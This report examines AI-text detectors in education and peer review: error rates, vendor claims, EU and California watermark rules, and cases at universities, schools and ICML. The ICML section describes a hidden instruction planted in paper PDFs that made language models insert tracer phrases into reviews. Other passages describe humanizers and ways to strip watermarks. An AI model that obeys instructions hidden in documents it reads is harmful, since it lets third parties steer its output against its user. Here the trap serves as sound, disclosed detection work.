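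| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, August 2026 | Abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | Pangram and GPTZero: none | More than 96% after disguise |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, October 2026 | 20,100 web pages | Pangram: 2 pages (0.01%) | Pangram: 29% of non-English texts |

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on entirely human text, but accuracy varies considerably by product. Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors. Pangram came first with an average score of 0.982 out of 1, followed by GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai scored slightly lower because it flagged more human text. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of its 19 false positives were passages of fiction.

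Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and Originality.ai kept false positives at or below 1% on the longer texts in Jabarian and Imas' test but struggled with very short ones. Pangram's error rates stayed below 1% even on most short texts.

Detectors' bigger weakness is the AI text they miss. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed few of the fiction imitations but about a quarter of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of one model's 33 scientific pieces. A detector may therefore miss the text of a student or scientist who gives a model samples of earlier work, perhaps only to keep a consistent tone, but catch a colleague's text that was prompted without samples.

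Researchers disagree about whether detectors can catch AI text that has been disguised by software sold as "humanizers". Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most such text, while *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found a year later that hardly any was detectable. The two tests used different texts, and detectors and humanizers had both changed in between, so neither result is likely to hold for long. Jabarian and Imas expected this kind of arms race and call for regular public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators require of banks.

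### What the vendors claim

Turnitin's software is used by many universities. Annie Chechitelli, who oversees the company's products, gives its detector a false positive rate of less than 1% in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites 0.51% from a Turnitin white paper and claims 0.004%, or one essay in 25,000, for Pangram's own product. None of the tests in the table covers Turnitin, and the company declined to let Bloomberg test its detector.

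Pangram's figure is plausible, since two false positives in 20,100 web pages is compatible with a true rate between about 0.001% and 0.04%, but the rate for student essays could differ. Epoch AI's result of zero false positives in 495 is also inconclusive, because a true rate of 0.6% could easily produce it. A university that checks 100,000 papers a year would get 600 false flags at a rate of 0.6% and four at 0.004%.

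It also matters whether the vendor is counting sentences or whole documents. Turnitin has given a false positive rate of 4% for single sentences, according to Bloomberg. A student who writes 50 sentences without any help should expect about two of them to be highlighted, so a highlighted sentence is very weak evidence. When a person submits several documents, the chance of a false flag is higher than the rate for one document. If that rate is 1% per essay and an applicant sends five, the chance of at least one false flag is close to 5%, assuming the errors are independent.

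Counting labels such as "mixed" as detections can raise a detector's false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results were also included. A vendor's best figure therefore doesn't apply to an institution that also acts on those results.

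### Human text that AI has edited

Tests so far have mostly compared purely human text with purely AI text, but much real writing mixes the two. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the journal's rule on AI use, which the software can't determine. If the journal bans all use of AI, the detector has caught a violation, but if the journal permits help with English, the detector has flagged an honest author whose ideas, data and argument are her own.

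Editing probably also explains some disagreements between detectors. Pangram and GPTZero both score close to perfectly on clean test sets, yet they disagreed about many of the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues collected. In nearly all of those cases, only Pangram had detected AI.

### How many flags are right?

When fewer of the clinic's drafts were wrong, a larger share of its error detector's flags were false alarms. The same happens when fewer essays are AI-written. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector whose sensitivity is 85%:

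| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 1% | 850 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 4% | 850 | 360 | 70% |
| 200 (2%) | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63% |

A lecturer with good reason to believe that very few of her students cheat should therefore trust a flag less. The vendor can't tell her how much less because it doesn't know how common cheating is in her class.

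The share of flags that are correct also depends on whether a university allows AI editing. Suppose 1,000 essays are AI-written, 2,000 are human-written but lightly edited by AI, and 7,000 are purely human. If the detector flags 85% of the AI-written essays, 38% of the edited ones and 1% of the purely human ones, it produces 850 + 760 + 70 = 1,680 flags. If the university forbids all use of AI, 96% of these flags are correct, but if it allows light AI editing, only 51% are.

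Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it can accept, then adjust each detector's threshold on suitable human texts until it stays below that limit, and only then compare how much AI text each detector catches. In their test, Pangram was the only detector that could meet a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The limit could be looser for a spam filter on product reviews, since wrongly deleting a review does little harm.

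### What the EU's code asks of providers

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* spells out how providers that sign it can meet their duty under Article 50 to make AI output detectable. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. Around 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Anthropic. Providers that sign commit themselves to:

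- watermarking free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words
- marking images, audio, video and text in documents twice, with signed metadata and a watermark
- offering detection free of charge, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is costly to run
- presenting results that ordinary people can understand, with the technique behind each result where feasible
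- making their watermark detectors work with those of other signatories by 2 February 2027

Without the last commitment, someone with a suspicious text would have to try every company's detector, which would be tedious and increase the chance of an error. If ten detectors each had a false positive rate of 1%, almost 10% of unmarked texts would set off at least one of them. The code lets providers choose a common way of sending queries, a shared detector, a readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, or something comparable. A signpost would reduce the number of tests needed.

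The code sets no maximum error rate. Providers have to measure their errors on varied content and test whether marks survive ordinary handling such as cropping, paraphrasing and translation. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use their own benchmarks. This is understandable for a young technology, but it means two companies can both comply even if one's detector misses far more than the other's.

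When people may see AI content, they should normally have access to the detector. But providers may limit tests for text watermarks to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. The restriction is meant to end when better methods become standard. Until then, a writer outside these groups may be unable to check whether her own article carries a watermark.

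The code treats forensic detectors as an optional extra, and its drafters described them as "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. Pangram's error rates were near zero, but the Act requires methods to be robust as well as accurate, and the same detectors did badly on disguised and imitative text. A mark also shows which company's system produced the content, which a general forensic flag does not.

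### Who can test for a mark today

Claude's text detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to the expert groups in the code and to selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act, and says it plans to expand access. Most people therefore can't test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) pointed out in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic also has a free checker for files, which reads Claude's signed metadata.

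OpenAI makes a similar division. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from 5 October, says that access to its text detector starts with researchers. OpenAI says anyone can upload an image or audio file to a public page that looks for signed metadata and SynthID watermarks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed access to Google's online SynthID detector as limited.

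The companies also differ in which text they mark. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region. OpenAI let developers opt in from October and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, Rijo reported. A university with access to every detector could therefore still find no watermark in an essay that an American student generated with ChatGPT.

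### California's verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free "AI detection tool" (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Duties for large platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of recording devices follow in 2027 and 2028.

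California changed parts of this within two months. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The new name is more accurate because the tool lets people assess whether the provider's own system made or changed a file, not whether AI in general did. The tool remains free, but providers may now use a third party's tool and set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. It disregards minor changes such as cropping and resizing.

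SB 1000 also dropped the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now applies to nearly any publicly accessible generative system in California that produces such content. Providers no longer have to offer users the visible label, but they must still include the hidden disclosure and, where technically feasible, make it permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The verification tool covers images, video and audio but not text, so it can't help a lecturer check a suspicious essay.

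## How have institutions used detectors, and where did they depart from the recommendations?

For several years, a lecturer who suspected that a student had used ChatGPT had no watermark to test for, so universities turned to forensic detectors, which judge an essay by its wording. A detector's score is itself an AI output, and a university that acts on it is a deployer, like the clinic. The advice on documentation, disclosure and human review therefore applies to the score too, and suggests four questions about any use of a detector:

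- Did the institution know how the detector works and how often it is wrong?
- Did the person judged know about the detector and its result?
- Did a competent reviewer have evidence beyond the score?
- Could the person appeal to someone who had not made the original decision?

### Turnitin's launch in April 2023

Many universities already paid Turnitin for software that compares essays with published texts to find copying. A lecturer can check a match by reading the source next to the essay. In April 2023, Turnitin added an AI detector to the same product, but lecturers had no source to check its scores against.

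Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* reports that the university had less than 24 hours' notice before Turnitin launched its AI detector, and at first could not switch it off. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1% and said that the software looked for patterns common in AI writing, but didn't specify which ones.

Vanderbilt tested Turnitin's AI detector for several months, talked to Turnitin and other universities, and then switched the detector off. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If the detector had existed then and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, it would have flagged about 750 by mistake. This estimate assumes that all the papers were human-written, and nearly all were, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. Vanderbilt did not report how many papers the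 detector actually flagged by mistake.

Vanderbilt also expected detection to become harder as AI improved. That was partly wrong, since the best detectors of 2026 almost never flag purely human professional prose, though they often miss disguised text. Its complaint about documentation was sounder, because a lecturer can't explain to a student how software reached a conclusion if the vendor won't explain it. Vanderbilt advised instructors to compare a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work, look for invented sources and talk to the student.

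A year later Turnitin claimed 99% accuracy for documents with at least 20% AI writing, according to Education Week (2024). A disciplinary panel needs to know how often the detector flags honest students, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Turnitin's Annie Chechitelli also told teachers not to rely on the detector alone.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) kept the detector for longer. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC. The total counts all referrals, not just wrongful accusations. Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had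 dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 if the total was right. She would not comment on how many students the university had wrongly accused.

Australian Catholic University (ACU)'s *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, staff guidance from May 2024, allowed lecturers to treat a Turnitin score as an initial flag but not to refer a student on that basis alone. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case in which the score was the only evidence. But the emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that ACU regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. A paramedic student who asked for further evidence received a copy of the original essay, identical to the AI report but without the highlighting.

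The guidance may have made the rule too easy to satisfy. Its other signs of AI use included invented references, which a lecturer can check, and an absence of typing errors, which any spellchecker can produce. A lecturer could have met the requirement for additional evidence by pairing a high score with an essay free of typing errors.

Students also had to do much of the investigating. ACU asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had ended. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. She believes this was partly why she missed out on a position. The university told another student that ten weeks was an acceptable time to spend on a case, citing the number of referrals and a shortage of staff.

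According to the internal documents, ACU knew about problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025. Broadley acknowledged the delays, expressed regret for the effect on some students and said the process had since improved significantly.

Students at the University of Melbourne have made similar complaints. The university says that Turnitin is only one piece of evidence, but UMSU, the student union, reports that students, advocates and tutors describe a less orderly process. One student received a formal accusation four months after handing in their essay.

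### Waterloo, Curtin and Washington State switch it off

The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives cost, unreliability and bias as the reasons, and adds that no product on the market can effectively identify generative AI. That last claim was too sweeping even then, because Pangram had done well in tests, but a university with only Turnitin's detector couldn't assume that it performed as well as Pangram.

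Curtin University, in Western Australia, gave different reasons. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that the university would turn off the detector on all campuses from 1 January 2026, to foster trust and clarity and as part of making assessments more secure. Curtin did not cite an error rate. It kept the software that looks for copied text and recommended that students use Grammarly's Authorship function, which records how they write a document. *GenAI use at Curtin*, which sets out its current policy, rules out all AI detection tools, not only Turnitin's, in the assessment of student work.

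Washington State University followed in February 2026 and gave the most detailed reasons. Davis (2026) wrote in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, that 33% of the hearing board's AI-use cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector's result and no other evidence. The university already had a policy against using a detector as the sole evidence, so instructors had been bringing cases that its rules could not support.

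To their credit, the boards applied the rule, but only after each student had been formally accused. The memo does not give the number of cases, and the 33% does not measure how often Turnitin was wrong. Some of those students may have used AI, and some falsely flagged students may have lost because the instructor had other evidence that looked convincing.

Davis' other figure, 1,485 false flags, is an estimate, though it often appears elsewhere as a count. It applies an assumed 1% false-flag rate, based on Turnitin's claims, to the 148,547 assessments that Washington State put through Turnitin in autumn 2024. The calculation also treats every assessment as human-written, which was roughly true of Vanderbilt's papers from 2022 but not of essays two years after ChatGPT's release. If AI had written a fifth of the assessments, a 1% rate would give about 1,190 false flags, and a 2% rate about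 2,380.

Students could not see the score, because Turnitin shows it only to instructors. Davis objected that a student therefore couldn't raise a problem before the instructor did. But if students could check the score before submission, a student could keep rewording an AI-written essay until the score fell. A university can more safely show the student the full result once an instructor decides to act on it.

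Switching off the software does not prevent false accusations, since instructors can still act on a hunch. Davis cited a paper in which even expert readers wrongly classified 4% or more of human texts as AI-written, and concluded that suspicion, like a detector's output, is not enough for a finding against a student. A committee at Boise State University reached a similar view that month in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), which advised against adopting detectors or accepting their output as evidence of misconduct.

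### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

Two weeks before the Washington State memo, a New York trial court annulled Adelphi University's finding that Orion Newby, a first-year student in a support programme for autistic students, had used AI. According to the judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby handed in a history essay in November 2024 after help from one of the programme's tutors. His professor gave it zero and met him three days later. Newby denied using AI to write it. The professor reported him the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and an admission that he had used Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text.

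Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer results from two other detectors, which had given the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop or have his registration blocked. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

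Justice Marber gave four reasons for annulling the finding:

- The professor's email undermined his own accusation, on which everything else rested.
- Adelphi hadn't given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct guarantees.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The same person had decided both the case and the appeal.

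The judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She did not decide whether he had used AI or whether Turnitin is accurate. According to Newsday, Adelphi had said in court papers that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading experience.

The reason based on the other detectors is weaker than it may seem. A student who tries enough detectors will probably find one that gives the desired answer, especially since some miss a lot of AI text. The officer could reasonably have given the two results little weight, but he had to consider them first. The professor's email is also ambiguous. He wrote that he thought somebody else would investigate, but not that he now believed Newby.

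The ruling, which a lawyer quoted by CBS News called "groundbreaking", has a narrower legal reach than that word suggests. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and Adelphi's rules entitled students to an adviser and a meaningful hearing. A university that promises less might win a similar case. The direct penalty was a workshop, but Newby had to go to court and wait more than a year to have the finding overturned.

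### Detectors in schools

In American schools, a teacher may adopt a detector that the institution did not choose. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) describes an English teacher who paid for detection tools herself because her students cheated so often. At least 13 states have passed laws about AI in education, but most of these laws direct agencies and school districts to write guidance, and few states offer concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

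*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 43% of teachers regularly used AI-content detectors in the 2024–25 school year. K-12 Dive put the figure at 39% a year earlier. Only 18% of teachers had received training that covered how to detect AI-written work, and 15% had training on how to respond to suspected misuse. Even if every teacher with detection training regularly used a detector, 25% of all teachers, more than half of the regular users, were using one without that training.

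More recent figures on policy are no better. Education Week (2026) reported in May that, of 2,069 teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026, 48% had received only informal guidance on AI and 34% had received none. That leaves about 18% with formal guidance, which may not mention detectors. The research organisation RAND had earlier found that 34% of teachers had policies specifically on AI and academic integrity (eSchool News, 2026).

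Education Week (2026) reported in March on another survey, in which only a third of middle and high school students said their school had a rule on using AI for homework, and 64% of high school students worried about being accused. That worry doesn't show how often false accusations happen. The closest figure from K-12 Dive is that one in five students said they, or someone they knew, had faced an accusation that was unproven or wrong. But a single case could lead a whole class to answer yes.

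NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland teacher who sent Ailsa Ostovitz, 17, a detector screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Ostovitz denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. The district had not paid for the software and advises staff not to rely on such tools. After Ostovitz's mother met with the teacher about two months later, the teacher no longer believed that her daughter had used AI.

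If the percentage was a likelihood, as the screenshot indicated, the detector had rated human authorship as more probable. Teachers can easily misread these scores because they mean different things in different products. A 30% score from GPTZero is a probability that AI was involved, whereas the same score from Turnitin is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI. Neither score measures how likely it is that a particular student cheated.

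### The defence of detectors

Turnitin and many instructors accept that detectors make mistakes, but defend their use by arguing that a score should start a conversation, with a teacher deciding what it means. Turnitin says on its website that a score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. It also shows an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%, because results in that range are less reliable. In a statement to NPR, the company put avoiding false accusations ahead of catching all AI writing.

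John Grady, who teaches literature at a high school near Cleveland, works much as the vendors recommend. He runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further only if the score is above 50%, when he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If both numbers are low, he asks the student to explain the flag. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, and he has them rewrite the essay for less credit.

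This is much better than lowering a grade because of a screenshot. The revision history is evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, and Grady knows his students' work. But his 75% is an impression, so it can't serve as an accuracy rate for the software. A nervous student might also admit to something she didn't do if a rewrite looks better than the alternative.

The school district pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers. Broward County in Florida, which has more than 230,000 students, is paying Turnitin over $550,000 for three years, or roughly 80 cents per student per year. An official there said that teachers use the software for conversation and feedback, not grading, and that it saves them time. At that price, it would be worth buying even if it saved each teacher only a few hours. The larger burden falls on students. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors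 and rewrites any sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

Honest students also lose if nobody looks for cheating. Suppose 40 students compete for ten scholarships, and five of them get top marks with essays that AI wrote. Up to five honest students miss out without knowing why. Critics of detectors rarely count these students, because no letter of accusation identifies them. Supporters tend to compare a detector with no checks at all, but the alternative is often a teacher's private suspicion, which can also fall on honest students and produces no score that anyone can challenge.

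The argument for detectors is strongest where teachers treat the score as a reason to investigate. ACU, Washington State and the Maryland school district all had policies or advice to that effect, but staff at each of them acted on a score alone. An instructor with 120 essays to mark has little time to gather other evidence, and a percentage on the screen already looks like a finding. Turnitin's warning therefore protects students only if the university refuses to open a case without other evidence.

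Universities have kept using detectors despite such problems. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (July 2026) compares American students with those in Britain and Australia, based on work that universities put through the company's detector between October 2025 and April 2026. Because the comparison relies on that detector, it can't serve as evidence that the detector is accurate.

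### How ICML caught its reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a similar problem in 2026 but handled evidence quite differently. Researchers who submit papers to such conferences also review one another's, and some do not want reviewers to feed their unpublished work into a language model. After surveying researchers, ICML set up two policies. Policy A banned language models in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper and polish the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A.

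ICML didn't use a forensic detector. It set a trap in the papers:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF file that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. Someone reading the paper in the normal way would not see it.
3. Software searched the reviews for the two phrases.
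4. A person inspected every flagged review, to make sure that the reviewer had not simply mentioned finding the hidden instruction.

The 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. A forensic detector would have made far more false accusations. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have wrongly accused about 40 people if half of the conference's roughly 80,000 reviews came under Policy A and all the reviewers were honest.

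The manual check only had to show that a language model had contributed to a flagged review, because the policy banned any use of one. Nobody judged whether the review was good, how much of it AI had written or what the reviewer had intended. The same two phrases would have proved little under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to have a model polish their text.

The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. This is a minimum count of the reviews that broke the rules. Most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, and a reviewer could avoid detection by deleting the phrases or not uploading the PDF. The method had also become public early in the review period, so it mainly caught careless reviewers.

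ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It removed 51 reviewers from the pool altogether because more than half of their reviews had used a language model, and deleted all their other reviews too. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merit. These were the papers for which 398 of the reviewers had served as the "reciprocal reviewer", an author who reviews in return for the conference considering the paper. (The first version of the announcement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and ICML later corrected it.)

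The penalty was severe, and many co-authors who had broken no rule also lost a paper. But reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that a breach could lead to the rejection of every submission on which the reviewer was an author. The announcement mentions human verification and expressions of regret from some reviewers, but no route of appeal. An error probability of one in 10,000 makes an appeal less urgent, but it is still needed because the calculation covers only coincidences. A reviewer might have another explanation, such as a colleague who helped with the review and used AI without saying so.

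ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, allows authors and reviewers to use language models in 2026 if they disclose it, and rejects papers that use them extensively without disclosure. This rule is harder to enforce than ICML's ban because organisers must judge how much AI use is "extensive". Invented references can be evidence of undisclosed use and are easy to check, but they only expose authors who failed to remove them.

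### The watermark that OpenAI held back

While universities were relying on forensic detectors, OpenAI had a potentially better source of evidence and didn't release it. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text, had debated it internally for about two years and had been able to release it for about one. Internal documents put its effectiveness at 99.9% when ChatGPT produced enough new text. (This was not the classifier that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2023.)

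OpenAI responded by expanding a blog post from that May. It confirmed that the watermark was highly accurate and worked well despite local changes such as paraphrasing. But it worried that people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also said it was concerned that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers.

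The *Journal* also reported a commercial reason. In a survey for OpenAI, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

Evasion is a weakness of detectors, as OpenAI's 2026 figures on edited text confirm. But a student who pastes an essay straight from ChatGPT makes no attempt to evade them, and ICML caught hundreds of professional researchers who had been no more careful. A detector that catches only the least careful cheats can still be useful, as long as nobody treats a negative result as proof of honesty.

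The argument about non-native speakers also counts partly against OpenAI's decision not to use a watermark. A watermark would have exposed people who used ChatGPT to improve their English, and some teachers might have punished them unfairly. Without one, teachers used forensic detectors, which in 2023 often flagged non-native speakers who had not used AI. A school can reduce the stigma of real use by permitting help with English, but this does not protect students who are flagged for AI use that never happened.

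OpenAI's commercial worry is defensible, because if one company marks its text and its competitors do not, students who want to cheat will switch, and the company will lose customers without making cheating much rarer. Voluntary advice does little to solve this. The watermarking commitments that OpenAI and other companies gave the White House in July 2023 covered sound and images but not text. The EU's rules apply to every provider in its market, and OpenAI began to offer a text watermark only after they took effect. This may change little for schools and universities outside the EU for now.

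### The cases compared

The table leaves out Curtin, which no longer uses detectors, and OpenAI, which did not use its watermark to judge anyone. "Not reported" means that the available accounts don't contain enough information to answer the question.

| Case | Workings and error rates documented? | Person judged told? | Evidence beyond the score? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 2023 | Barely: a claimed 1% false positive rate and no detailed explanation | Not reported | The university recommended it when it switched the detector off | Not reported |
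| ACU, 2024 | Partly: staff guidance warned of false positives | Yes, but often at the end of the semester | Required, but often missing according to the ABC | Students could respond, but say that ACU ignored or dismissed their complaints |
| Washington State, 2023–2026 | Partly: the university had the vendor's disputed error rate | Students couldn't see the score before the instructor did | Required, but missing in the third of hearing cases that ended in "not responsible" for that reason | A board heard cases and cleared those students; further appeal not reported |
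| Adelphi, 2024 | Not examined by the court | Yes, after the essay had received zero | Disputed: Adelphi cited the professor's judgement, but the judge found no valid basis for the finding | Only to the officer who had made the decision, until a court intervened |
| Maryland teacher, 2025 | Not reported; the district had warned staff about such tools | Yes, with a screenshot | None reported | No reply to the student; the teacher changed course after meeting her mother |
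| Ohio teacher, 2025 | Partly: GPTZero explains how to read its scores | Yes, in a conversation | Yes: revision history and the student's own account | Not reported |
| ICML, 2026 | Yes: published method and calculated error probability | Told of the ban and possible penalty in advance, and of the result | Yes: two hidden phrases, with a manual check of every flag | None mentioned in the announcement |

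## What should happen after a detector flags someone's work?

Australian Catholic University and Washington State both required evidence beyond the detector's score. Such a rule protects students only if the extra evidence helps a reviewer distinguish an honest essay from an AI-written one. A reviewer who sees only the score adds nothing, because she cannot tell when the detector is wrong. She needs evidence that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as the score.

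### Working out the odds

Suppose again that AI wrote one in ten essays and that the detector has 85% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. Before a flag, the odds that AI wrote an essay are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 85 (85% divided by 1%), which gives about 9 to 1. For each further piece of evidence, the reviewer multiplies the odds by how many times as likely that evidence is if AI wrote the essay as if the student did.

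Now the student produces a full drafting history, with notes, false starts and three weeks of changes. If a human author is 20 times more likely to have such a history than someone who used AI, the odds that AI wrote the essay fall from about 9:1 to about 1:2, so she probably wrote it herself.

A second detector adds little evidence if both detectors react to predictable wording, because the second will usually flag the same honest essays as the first. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the AI-written essays that the first one flagged, and 80% of the honest essays it flagged. A second flag then raises the odds that an essay is AI-written to only about 11 to 1. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, it would raise them to about 800 to 1.

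Different detectors have made the same errors. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 test on essays by non-native English writers, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 essays, according to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026). Their false-positive rate averaged 61.3%, so if their errors had been independent, only about three essays would have been flagged by all seven.

Newer detectors don't always make the same mistakes. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing the same text lowered its AI score on some detectors and raised it on others. A second detector that disagrees can therefore be informative, unless someone ran several and reported only the result they wanted.

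Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue in *Heads we win, tails you lose* that no combination of detector scores, style markers, past writing and missing drafts can show that misconduct is more likely than not, partly because nobody knows how many students use AI. Their example doesn't support a claim that strong. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, a flag is more likely wrong than right only if AI wrote about 1% of the essays or fewer, and few lecturers would now assume a share that low.

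A better reason for caution is that the 1% false positive rate is an average over many writers. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of essays by people who write like this student, a flagged essay is about as likely to be the student's own work as AI-generated.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The percentages in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. Each row starts again from odds of about 9 to 1.

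| What the reviewer finds | How often, if the student wrote it | How often, if AI wrote it | New odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full drafting history, which the course required | 80% | 4% | 1 to 2 |
| No history, though the course required one | 20% | 96% | 45 to 1 |
| No history, and nobody had asked for one | 90% | 99.5% | 10 to 1 |
| A good oral explanation, a week later | 80% | 40% | 5 to 1 |
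| A poor oral explanation, a week later | 20% | 60% | 28 to 1 |
| Several sources that don't exist | 0.5% | 10% | 190 to 1 |
| The detector also flags her supervised writing | 30% | 1% | 1 to 3 |
| A provider's watermark | 1% | 20% | 190 to 1 |
| No watermark from that provider | 99% | 80% | 8 to 1 |

Drafts and version history can shift the odds a lot because they are evidence the detector doesn't use. Their absence means little unless students knew they had to keep them, and Bassett and colleagues rightly want that requirement in the written assignment. They also warn that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a convincing history. If 16% of students who used AI could fake a full history, instead of 4%, having one would lower the odds of AI use only to about 2 to 1.

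Recording how people write intrudes on their privacy. Turnitin offers software that lets staff replay how a document was written, with details of pasted text, typing patterns and time spent. In a class of 300 where AI wrote 30 essays, the detector would wrongly flag about three students, so the university would be recording all 300 to clear those three. Bassett and colleagues fear that students who expect to be watched will stop experimenting and stick to safe, formulaic prose. A less intrusive arrangement would let students keep the record themselves and show it only if someone questions their work.

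Asking the student to explain her essay aloud shows whether she understands it, which isn't quite the same as whether she wrote it. A student can study an AI-written essay the night before the interview, and one who wrote her own can forget her argument after four months. The interview should therefore happen soon, and preferably in person. The University of Sydney's *Town Hall April 2025* (2025) included a case study of AI transcribing and assisting in online oral exams.

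Invented references are strong evidence because a reviewer can check whether a source exists without judging the writing style. Bassett and colleagues point out that a university often doesn't need to decide whether AI was involved, since submitting invented references is misconduct whoever invented them. The reviewer does have to distinguish an invented source from a real one cited with the wrong year or a garbled title.

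A student's older work is better used to test the detector than to judge the flagged essay. Lecturers often compare the two and treat a better style as suspicious, but people improve, and they write differently about different subjects. If the detector also flags work the student wrote under supervision, it is probably reacting to the student's style, and its result for the essay deserves little weight. Uploading the older work would create another privacy problem unless the university had a contract that protected it.

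Testing for a provider's watermark is a real second check on whether a model chose the words, because the test doesn't depend on style. However, both this test and the forensic detector may wrongly flag an essay that a student wrote herself and then, with permission, had a model translate.

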